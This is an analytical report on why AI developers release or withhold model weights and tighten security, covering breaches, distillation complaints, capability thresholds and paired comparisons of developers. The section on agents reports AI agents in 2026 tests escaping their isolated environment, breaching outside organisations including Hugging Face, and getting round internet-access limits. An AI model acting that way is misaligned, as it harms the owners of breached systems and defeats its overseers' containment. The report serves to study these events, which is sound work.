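OpenAI's 2023 breach led to no visible security overhaul. According to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, the hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems that held its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and, they believed, had no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson (2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*) that it had fixed the underlying problem and continued to invest in security.

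Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it, disputed his account of its security, and said that it had dealt with the breach before he joined. Its executives and Aschenbrenner disagreed about how much the same theft mattered, which suggests that an incident affects a company's posture only through someone's judgement of what might happen next.

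No public evidence links the breach to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's technical details from its March 2023 report. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons, and it is unclear whether the breach happened before the report.

The clampdown on staff access that the Financial Times reported in July 2025 followed OpenAI's claim in January that DeepSeek had improperly copied its models through distillation. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises the newspaper's report, quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team as saying the episode made the company "much more rigorous". OpenAI had strengthened its defences against distillation and expanded its security staff. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach. A company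 has an obvious motive to deny that a rival prompted its actions, but distillation requires no breach, so both statements can be true.

Most of the tightening had begun before DeepSeek released R1. OODA Loop dates its start to 2024. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI had built o1 under "tenting", its name for these limits on what staff could know. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. At launch, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and hiding the reasoning made the model harder to copy from its answers. SiliconANGLE also lists retired general Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board among the security measures, and he had joined by the summer of 2024.

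DeepSeek therefore explains why OpenAI moved faster, but not why it started. The same is true of a smaller attack in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that a suspected China-based group emailed malware to OpenAI employees, and that the company's existing controls stopped the messages before they reached staff accounts.

Companies that had reported no such losses also tightened their practices. The New York Times found in July 2024 that Anthropic, which had disclosed no theft like OpenAI's, was already locking down its technical operations. In spring 2025 Google and Anthropic began showing users summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the full text, before either had publicly accused a rival of distillation. The dates are consistent with Google and Anthropic having learned from OpenAI's experience, but also with all three companies protecting increasingly valuable models.

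OpenAI also responded to DeepSeek's success by promising an open-weight model, for competitive reasons that Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* emphasises too. A company that felt only threatened would have had no reason to publish weights that its rivals could study. The threat explanation accounts for OpenAI's new secrecy about methods, but not for the open model it was preparing at the same time.

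### Anthropic's complaint

In February 2026 Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies got around this by using resellers, which spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one Anthropic closed.

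Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. The company also used the complaint to argue for export controls, saying that Chinese developers' progress depended partly on abilities taken from American models. This gave it a reason to stress the scale of the copying, though not necessarily to invent it.

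In response, Anthropic built tools to spot suspicious patterns, shared warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, and tightened identity checks on the types of account that copiers used most. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. None of this changed what Anthropic published. Some of the detection must have existed earlier, because the company caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

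Despite the new defences, Anthropic alleged four months later that Alibaba-linked operators had run a campaign larger than the three earlier ones combined. Copying may have increased, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. Shivam adds that developers reportedly found Claude Opus 4.8 calling itself "Qwen" in some Chinese-language tests, which led to claims that Claude had absorbed Alibaba's outputs too. Anthropic did not accept this as proof.

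### Agents that reached outside systems

The incidents of summer 2026 involved developers' own models. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can take actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each step. The agents escaped their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Both companies had built their security mainly to prevent theft, and they now also had to contain their own models.

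OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced risky work for a time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models, including training. The Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to the September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier ones.

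These pauses are the quickest and clearest responses to incidents in the record, but they concerned training and testing and left each company's policy on weights and publication unchanged. OpenAI's first pause also overlapped with its worries about a new model, GPT-6 Astra, so it is hard to separate the effect of those worries from the effect of earlier events.

Others drew the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face incident. Shivam reports Nvidia's account that closed AI services could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers and blocked some of the investigators' work. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions. American officials were debating whether such incidents justified restricting open models, and Nvidia's alliance used the case to argue against restrictions.

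### GPT-2 and the first foreseen danger

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 before anyone had misused it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it listed four uses it feared:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of people online
- automated abuse or fake posts on social media
- automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

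OpenAI hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations reproduced its work at first, while others discussed the problem. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, and did not claim that withholding the model would prevent these harms. It called the decision an experiment that might be wrong and promised to discuss it again in six months. EFF, a digital rights group, agreed that the risks deserved debate, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

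OpenAI then released the model in steps, so that it could look for misuse of a weaker version before releasing a stronger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) says this gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When OpenAI released a version with 345 million weights in May 2019, it said it had considered how easily people could produce convincing text with each size, how soon others would publish similar models, signs of actual misuse, and demand for legitimate uses. It thought the 345-million version was much less risky than the full one, and that many other groups could produce a similar model anyway. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

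OpenAI restricted GPT-2 when it expected harm and released it when the harm did not appear, which supports the threat explanation. But OpenAI had not specified how much danger would justify withholding a model, so it could have defended almost any decision in November 2019. Developers later tried to set that threshold in advance.

### From a test result to a security measure

To apply a capability threshold, a developer runs proxy tests for the dangerous ability during training, since it cannot have someone build a weapon to test the model directly. It then estimates how much the tests may understate the danger. If it cannot rule out that the model has the ability, it applies the protections the threshold requires before going further.

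A simplified version of that judgement is

S + e + g ≥ T

where S is the model's test score, T the threshold, e an allowance for what the test may have missed, and g the improvement the developer expects before the next test, for example because users find better ways to prompt the model. No developer publishes a formula this simple. In the invented example below, three developers have the same model and the same threshold of 100.

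| Developer | Score (S) | Allowance for missed ability (e) | Expected improvement (g) | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 10 | 24 | 104 | Adds protections |
| Tests more often | 70 | 10 | 8 | 88 | Waits |
| Trusts the test | 70 | 0 | 24 | 94 | Waits |

Two companies can therefore respond differently to the same danger without either breaking its rules.

Anthropic's third level of protections, which it turned on in May 2025, is the clearest real case. The threshold for these protections was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the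 threshold. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

Besides slowing the flow of data out of its systems, Anthropic required a second person to approve access to the weights and added filters that blocked requests for help with such weapons. Its 2023 policy had described this level of protection before the model existed, and no theft or attack prompted the change. Anthropic had earlier thought its models needed less protection. In June 2024 its president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that someone else who had the company's latest technology probably could not do great harm with it. Less than a year later, the company added the protections after a more capable model produced a worrying test result.

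Competitors reached similar conclusions soon afterwards. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT's new agent as a precaution, and in August Google reported that a version of Gemini had reached an early-warning level for dangerous weapons knowledge. All three companies acted within about ten weeks, and none was responding to an attack. Imitation may explain some of this, but the simpler explanation is that all three companies' models had become more capable.

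### Testing a model before giving it away

OpenAI would not be able to withdraw gpt-oss after releasing it in August 2025, so it had to consider how others might modify the model. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and trained it to solve security puzzles that involve breaking into computer systems. They then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the best open-weight models.

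The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both areas. It did slightly better than other open models on some biological tests, but added little to the capabilities anyone could already download. OpenAI, which had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests, cited these results in deciding to release the model. It still had competitive reasons to want an open model, but a bad enough result would presumably have stopped or further delayed the release.

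This test led to openness, which the threat explanation should also allow for. If expected danger leads developers to close models, reassuring results should make release easier. Because the test compares a model with other open models, it could support releasing a model one year and withholding an equally dangerous one another year. The test considers how much danger a release would add, which depends on what other developers have already released.

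OpenAI's researchers could test only the attacks they thought of, and someone might later find a more effective way to train the model for harmful uses. Outside experts reviewed the work, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In the April 2025 version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. For hacking, Critical roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

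In August 2026, while Astra was unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the model reaching the Critical level and paused some internal work on it. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level for hacking and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

The threshold triggered protections during development, which reduced the chance that someone would steal or misuse Astra before its release, and limits on access, which reduced the chance that customers would use it for attacks. The rule requiring protections during development was more than a year old when the Hugging Face incident happened, but the incident made the danger easier to believe and may have led OpenAI to apply the rule more strictly.

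### Companies that write their own rules

One objection is that developers write these thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, so they can choose a threshold that never restricts them, or change it when it does.

In May 2025, eight days before it turned on its third level of protections, Anthropic revised its policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. RAND's experts had broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its protections fell behind. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident,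 so it was revising them in the same weeks that it had to apply them to Astra.

This weakens the claim that thresholds bind developers, but self-written rules can still affect behaviour. Because Anthropic had published its policy, outsiders could see what it had removed and when. California also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and can fine them if they do not. The law leaves most of the content to the company, so the state can more easily fine a developer for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one.

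A better test is whether a developer ever gives something up to keep to its own threshold. Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and OpenAI gave up selling Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to most customers. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. These losses are real, though a company may also restrict a model to avoid lawsuits, regulation or another public accident.

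Thresholds also require a much bigger change from open developers than from closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI were already withholding the weights of their leading models, so a threshold required them to add security or limit some uses. A developer that releases the weights of its best model would have to stop. In its first safety framework, in February 2025, Meta committed not to release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the danger, and in October 2026 it judged that Muse Spark's weights could be released. DeepSeek and Moonshot had published no comparable thresholds when they released R1 and Kimi K2. The threat explanation can account for what a company with a threshold will do when a test goes badly, but something else, such as the founders' beliefs, is needed to explain why some companies set thresholds and others did not.

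## Which factors explain the differences between developers

DeepSeek released R1 without publishing a capability threshold, and four months later Anthropic tightened its protections because it had published one. The danger of the models can't explain that difference alone, since both companies' models were improving, and none of the other explanations accounts for every developer. Comparing two developers can narrow the possibilities if they share most of the suspected causes but behave differently.

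### How paired comparison works

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill called this logic the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). If two cases match in every respect but one, and an effect appears in only one of them, the respect in which they differ is the cause or a necessary part of it. For example, if two fields have the same soil, seed and weather, and only the field with fertiliser gives a heavy crop, the fertiliser made the difference.

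No two AI developers match that closely, so the method works mainly by elimination. A factor that two developers share cannot explain on its own why they differ. Mill also described a method of agreement, which compares cases with the same outcome. If two developers both release their best models and only one is Chinese, then being based in China is not necessary for releasing them.

Mill doubted that these methods could settle questions about societies, because nobody would ever find two nations alike in everything except, for example, their trade policy. Comparisons of AI developers have the same problem. If two companies differ in three possible causes, any one of them or any combination could be responsible, which gives seven possible explanations. With five differences, there are 31. Companies can also adopt the same policy for different reasons, so a cause that is missing in one case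 may be decisive in another. Paired comparisons can therefore refute a simple rule much more easily than they can prove a complicated one.

The table shows the companies compared, as of December 2026. It includes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which is not one of the nine developers, because it is the best available example of a Chinese company with a closed flagship model.

| Developer | Home | Main income | Strongest model | Other weights released |
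|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Access to models | Closed | None |
| OpenAI | United States | Access to models | Closed | gpt-oss |
| Google | United States | Advertising | Closed | Gemma |
| Meta | United States | Advertising | Closed | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark 1.2 |
| ByteDance | China | Advertising | Closed | Seed-OSS |
| DeepSeek | China | Access to models | Open | Earlier models |
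| Moonshot | China | Access to models | Open | Earlier models |
| Mistral | France | Access to models and services | Open | Many smaller models |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are the most similar developers. Both are American, sell access to their models, compete at the frontier and have published capability thresholds. Their public disclosures are also similar. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic adequately answered every question that OpenAI did, except on rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules for keeping and deleting users' data, and that it also answered some that OpenAI did not. Yet OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss, while Anthropic has released no model weights.

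The home government, the sale of access and a place near the frontier are therefore not enough to explain the difference. The business model could still help explain it, because Anthropic and OpenAI have a different mix of customers. 字母榜's *张一鸣反对梁文锋* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that ChatGPT has about 800 million monthly users. A business with its own engineers can run a free model instead of paying for Claude, whereas few people who chat with ChatGPT would set up a model at home. Releasing a small free model might therefore cost Anthropic more sales than it would cost OpenAI. But OpenAI also sells to businesses, and neither company has published an estimate of the sales it would lose.

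Developers could judge the danger of releasing gpt-oss by the model's absolute ability or by how much risk the release would add. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A developer that looks at absolute ability could take those results as a reason to withhold the weights. OpenAI considered the added risk and released them, because DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had scored about the same. Anthropic has never proposed releasing a model's weights, so outsiders don't know which rule it would apply.

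Founders' beliefs also explain some of the differences, but less than they seem to. Amodei's fear of dangerous models explains why Anthropic keeps its flagship models closed, but not why it has no small open model, since he has called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. OpenAI also had to live up to a founding promise of openness, which Anthropic never made.

Whether Anthropic releases the weights of one of its 2023 models would be a good test of why it withholds weights. Anthropic no longer sells those models, and anyone can download better ones, so a release would lose few sales and add little danger. If Anthropic tested such a model, judged it harmless and still withheld the weights, the likelier reasons would be that it wanted to hide its methods or saw nothing to gain.

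### Meta and Google

Meta and Google both get most of their money from advertising, are subject to American law and have frameworks for testing dangerous models. But Google has never released the weights of a Gemini model, while Meta released those of its flagship Llama models for nearly two years. The difference was smaller by December 2026, because Meta was also keeping its strongest models closed. Even so, Meta had released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a recent flagship, and Google had released only Gemma's.

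Advertising income therefore cannot explain the difference. CafeF's *Canh bạc AI trị giá 600 tỷ USD* compares ByteDance with Meta and reports that most of ByteDance's $186 billion in revenue last year came from advertising, yet ByteDance's flagship is closed. Google and ByteDance both have a large cloud business that sells computing and access to models together, which Meta had not built by then. Alibaba has one too, and it also offers its largest models only as a service while releasing smaller ones. A small free model can bring customers to the cloud, and a closed flagship keeps them from moving to another cloud that hosts the same weights. Amazon also sells cloud services, so it would be an exception to this pattern if Ergo is its best model.

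Google's competitive position seems to explain its closed flagship models better than its need to protect its search business, which a free chatbot might undercut. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has a similar business to protect. It kept its models closed at first, but has since released the weights of some of its flagships, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes. So search advertising does not force a company to stay closed. Google has often led the world in language models, which Baidu has never done. Competitive position also fits Meta, whose models trailed the best closed ones when it released them.

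Google's cloud business, its stronger models and Zuckerberg's views on openness therefore all remain possible explanations for the difference between Meta and Google. Old Gemini models could help to distinguish between them. Google gave up little revenue by retiring its 2023 models, and releasing their weights now would not help a rival catch up. If Google still refused to release them, its managers' preferences or its lawyers' worries would look more important than sales or competition.

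### DeepSeek and ByteDance

In June, 杨's *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (2026) reported that ByteDance offers its main language model, Seed 2.1, through its Doubao assistant, its coding tool and a paid interface. But in August 2025 ByteDance released a model with 36 billion weights under a permissive licence, according to its *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025). 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*, which relays a Bloomberg report, omits this release and states that ByteDance has not opened its weights to developers. The Information more accurately called ByteDance the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all proprietary, according to World Journal's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴*.

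DeepSeek releases its best model and ByteDance does not, though both answer to the same government, so being based in China does not determine whether a company releases its best model. Competitive position explains the difference even less well. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 ByteDance's best language model ranked 21st on a global leaderboard, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked second. ByteDance's chief executive told staff that the gap with the leading foreign models had widened. If companies opened their models when they trailed and closed them when they led, ByteDance would be open and Moonshot would be closed, but the reverse is true.

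Concern about danger probably doesn't explain ByteDance's policy either. Its AI division set up a safety team only in October 2026 and planned to recruit about ten core researchers, according to 聯合新聞網. By then, ByteDance had been selling closed models for years. It may have worried about misuse without a dedicated team, but there is no public sign that this decided its release policy.

The business model explanation fits better, because ByteDance has a large audience that does not depend on having the best model. CIW's *China's AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* reports that ByteDance's Doubao app had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, more than the second-placed Chinese AI app and third-placed DeepSeek combined. 字母榜 reports that ByteDance's AI business was said to earn about $4 billion a year, while DeepSeek earned $400 million to $500 million, nearly all from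 its paid interface. ByteDance also trains on Doubao conversations by default, while DeepSeek gets no data from companies that run its models on their own machines.

Relative to its size, DeepSeek seems to risk more than ByteDance by being open, which complicates the contrast between them. As a rough calculation, if releasing the weights cost each company a quarter of its AI revenue, ByteDance would lose about $1 billion and DeepSeek $100 million to $125 million. But ByteDance would lose only about half a percent of its total revenue, while DeepSeek would lose nearly a quarter. The $1 billion estimate is probably too high, because ByteDance's AI revenue includes rented computing power and a video model, which people would keep paying for.

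According to a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors on 20 May 2026 that the company sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and that this leaves outside hosts no profit. Huxiu published the transcript in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), warning that DeepSeek had not confirmed it and that software had transcribed and edited the recording.

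To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a server costs $300,000 and DeepSeek earns $30,000 a month from it. An outside host that charges the same price but runs the model less efficiently might serve only 40% as many requests on the same machine, earning $12,000 a month. It would need 25 months to recover the cost of the server, before paying for staff or electricity, and a newer model would probably appear first. DeepSeek's low price would therefore protect its sales almost as well as secrecy could, provided that DeepSeek stays more efficient than other hosts and nobody is willing to host the model at a loss.

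Liang's stated beliefs agree with his commercial reasoning. According to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he said DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself. He thought small start-ups lacked the resources for frontier research and large companies struggled to organise it, so a company of DeepSeek's size could share its models safely. He also told the investors that he saw no benefit in ByteDance's closed models. These remarks are more persuasive than a public speech would be because he made them to prospective investors, who usually don't want to hear that a company will give its product away. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that DeepSeek had just completed its first outside fundraising, at a valuation of roughly $52 billion. The investors knew about this policy when they accepted the terms, though, and 字母榜 adds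 that the share structure gives them no say over strategy.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has never publicly explained why its models are closed, but he has explained a related choice. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that he barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Zhang describes this as patience, while Tom's Hardware's *Ces employés de ByteDance utilisent des IA américaines, ils sont virés illico* relays The Information's account that ByteDance feared American retaliation against TikTok. The 2023 date favours Zhang's explanation, since the ban came well before the current sanction threats, but TikTok was already under political pressure in Washington by then.

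DeepSeek and ByteDance are both subject to Chinese law, but ByteDance also has a large business, TikTok, that the American government can damage. DeepSeek has no such business, which makes the two companies less closely matched. This difference could make ByteDance more cautious about releasing powerful models openly, though no public evidence shows that it did.

This comparison therefore rules out neither business interests nor beliefs. Figures on where people run DeepSeek's models would help separate the two. If outside hosts already serve most of the paying users, Liang is giving up a lot of money, and his beliefs must be part of the reason. If DeepSeek keeps nearly all of those users, openness costs it little, and a purely commercial founder might have made the same choice. If ByteDance keeps its language models closed both while it trails and after it catches up, its position in the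 race can't be the reason. That test may be years away, since City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that Zhang plans to spend up to $70 billion over three years but doesn't expect to match the leading American developers before 2029 or 2030.

### Mistral and the Chinese open-weight developers

Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish the weights of their leading models, and all trail the best closed models. DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, but Mistral is French, so Chinese policy is not necessary for a company to open its flagship. A chip shortage caused by American export controls is not necessary either. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had, but Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips freely.

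A founder's firm belief in openness does not seem necessary either. Liang has kept his promise to release DeepSeek's best models, whereas Mistral's founders have gone back and forth on releasing theirs.

The remaining factors are competitive position and the business model. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones over the past year, and Mistral has trailed too. All three companies also charge for hosting or other services around their free models. But by Lambert's October count, Mistral's published models also trailed many Chinese ones, and competition from those free models made it harder for Mistral to charge.

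Governments may still matter indirectly, through customers who don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Buyers who distrust Chinese apps can run DeepSeek's weights themselves, and a European ministry wary of American services can do the same with Mistral's. The French and Chinese companies would then be open for the same commercial reason, although their governments want different things. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* quotes an AI investor who sees more companies abroad turning to open models. That fits this account but doesn't show that distrust is the reason, since lower prices alone could explain the shift. A survey asking buyers whether they would still choose Mistral or DeepSeek if a closed American model cost the same would help separate the two explanations.

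China's draft export rules could also help show which of the two accounts better explains Mistral's openness. Suppose Beijing refused licences for the largest models, so that Moonshot's next one stayed closed while Mistral faced no new restriction. If Mistral then began charging for its flagship again, competition from free Chinese models had probably been keeping it open. If Mistral kept releasing weights, its customers' wish for independence would be a better explanation.

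### Whether openness and security have the same causes

The pairs so far concern only the release of weights. If one cause, such as a founder's fear of misuse, determined both openness and security, security should be strongest at the companies that withhold the most and weak at those that publish their weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't follow that pattern. They differ on whether to release any weights, but Wang and colleagues gave them the same score for what they disclose about protecting weights, and each has tightened its protections after tests of a new model. Anthropic's reasons for not releasing a small model have not made it visibly more secure than OpenAI. DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern either, since it publishes its best weights but has reportedly restricted some employees' foreign travel.

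A different idea is that security depends on how valuable and how dangerous the remaining secrets are. Economists would put it as a choice of spending. A company loses

L = V + wH

if someone steals a secret, where V is the commercial loss, H the harm to other people and w how much the company cares about that harm. If every extra $20 million spent on security cuts the chance of theft by 63%, and the chance would be 50% with no spending at all, total cost is lowest when the company spends

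20 × ln(L ÷ 40)

in millions of dollars. Below a loss of $40 million, spending nothing is cheapest. The table uses invented losses.

| What the company is guarding | Commercial loss (V) | Harm it counts (wH) | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose weights it has published | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A weak closed model | $100 million | 0 | $18 million |
| A strong closed model | $1 billion | 0 | $64 million |
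| A strong closed model that could help build weapons | $1 billion | $4 billion | $97 million |
| The methods for its next model | $1 billion | 0 | $64 million |

A developer that releases its weights no longer has to protect them, but it still has methods to protect, so open and closed developers may guard their methods equally hard. In the example, a founder who treats the loss as five times as large spends only about 50% more on security, because each further cut in risk costs more than the last. An unusually cautious founder might therefore be hard to spot from outside.

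DeepSeek fits this account rather well. Liang told investors that keeping his team together was the one thing he could not compromise on. Once the weights are public, DeepSeek's value lies in that team. He also said that openness gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together. If so, DeepSeek publishes its models and guards its people for the same reason, to keep its staff. However, the state rather than the company may have wanted the travel limits.

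OpenAI's behavior also supports this account. It published gpt-oss and restricted its own staff in the same summer, which a general preference for openness or secrecy would not explain.

Whether a model's value or its danger matters more is harder to say, because the strongest models usually have the most of both. The closest to a clean comparison comes from Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025 and applied its third level of protections only to Opus 4. Both models came from a company with the same founders, under the same government. Opus 4 was the one with worrying test results, which favours danger as the explanation. But it was also more capable and had a higher price, so a company guarding its sales might have made the same distinction. Such a company probably wouldn't have added the filters on questions about biological weapons,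 because they limit what customers can do and protect no revenue.

ByteDance's video models could better separate the two motives. The company leads in video generation and sells it, and a video model is of little use to someone building a weapon. If ByteDance guards those weights more tightly than those of its weaker language models, it is protecting sales. Meta could provide another test. It had a valuable model to protect during the months when Muse Spark was closed, but it no longer had that reason to protect Muse Spark 1.2 once it published the weights. Neither company has described its protections in enough detail to judge.

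Independent inspections could settle whether developers' security depends on the value and danger of what they protect or on a general attitude to openness. Inspectors would need to rate several developers on one scale, such as RAND's five levels, and rate the security of weights and methods separately. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the most useful to inspect. If value and danger drive security, the three should protect their methods to a similar degree and differ mainly in how they guard their weights. If a general attitude to openness drives it, DeepSeek should be the laxest on both.

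## Which factors explain each change of course

Comparing developers in pairs cannot explain why a single developer changed course. When Meta closed its flagship model in April 2026, it had the same chief executive, home government and main source of income as when it gave Llama 2 away, so some other cause must have changed. We can use the eighteen numbered shifts to check which causes changed at the right times, if we first state each explanation as a rule that the shifts could contradict.

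### Five rules

| Explanation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Business model | A developer sells its best model to anyone who will pay and keeps the weights and methods private. It releases models that it does not sell or has replaced with better ones. |
| Competitive position | A developer keeps a model private if it beats every open model of its time, and releases it if it does not. |
| Founders' beliefs | A developer moves in the direction that its founders, or the founder of its AI laboratory, favoured before it had a model to sell. |
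| Government | A developer moves in the direction that its home government's latest AI law, order or published policy encourages. |
| Threat | A developer restricts access or tightens security after a harm or a worrying test, and opens up only after finding little danger. |

Of the five rules, the competitive position rule most plausibly predates the evidence, because it simplifies a finding that Habibi published on 22 January 2025, before the last nine shifts. The other four were worded for this reference with the benefit of hindsight.

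In the next table, P means the rule predicted the direction of the shift, X means it predicted the opposite, and a dash means it does not address the shift. When a row covers two releases, the rule gets a P only if it fits both. A question mark means a reasonable reader could reverse the mark, for the reason given in the last column. All the marks are judgements made for this report.

| No. | Shift | Business | Position | Beliefs | Government | Threat | Why some marks are contested |
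|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI holds back, then releases GPT-2 | X? | P | P? | – | P | Business: a profit-making arm followed within a month. Beliefs: OpenAI's 2018 charter expected less publishing, but its 2015 announcement promised more |
| 2 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 | P | P | P? | – | – | Beliefs: as in row 1 |
| 3 | Meta gives researchers LLaMA | P | X? | P | – | X? | Position: only approved researchers got it. Threat: the approval process followed Galactica's failure |
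| 4 | OpenAI omits GPT-4's details | P | P | P? | – | – | Beliefs: as in row 1 |
| 5 | Meta releases Llama 2 | P | X | P | – | X | |
| 6 | Google releases Gemma | P | P | – | – | – | |
| 7 | Mistral sells Large | P | P | X | X | – | |
| 8 | xAI releases Grok-1 and 2.5 | X? | P | P | – | – | Business: xAI had a better model on sale in 2025, but not in March 2024 |
| 9 | DeepSeek releases R1 | X | X | P | P | – | |
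| 10 | Anthropic adds protections | – | – | P | – | P | |
| 11 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 and K3 | X | X | – | P | – | |
| 12 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss | P | P | X? | P? | P? | Beliefs: as in row 1. Government: official support came after the announcement. Threat: tests cleared a release OpenAI had already promised |
| 13 | Mistral releases Large 3 and 4 | X | P? | P | P? | – | Position: Large 4 may match the best open models. Government: European relief may not cover models this large |
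| 14 | Anthropic limits Mythos | X | – | P | – | P | |
| 15 | Meta closes Muse Spark | P? | P | X | X | – | Business: Meta began charging three months later |
| 16 | Meta releases Muse Glimmer | P | P | P | P | X? | Threat: Glimmer is a small model |
| 17 | OpenAI limits Astra | X | – | P? | – | P | Beliefs: as in row 1 |
| 18 | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 | P? | P | P | P | P? | Business: Meta promised this while 1.2 was its best model. Threat: a Meta model had hacked another company two months earlier |

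### How the ranking moves

Each explanation's score below is the number of shifts it predicts minus the number it contradicts. The next two columns show the score with contested marks reversed, first only those that help the explanation and then only those that hurt it. The last column excludes Meta's five shifts.

| Rule | Predicted | Contradicted | Not addressed | Score | Contested marks go against it | Contested marks go its way | Without Meta |
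|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' beliefs | 13 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Competitive position | 11 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
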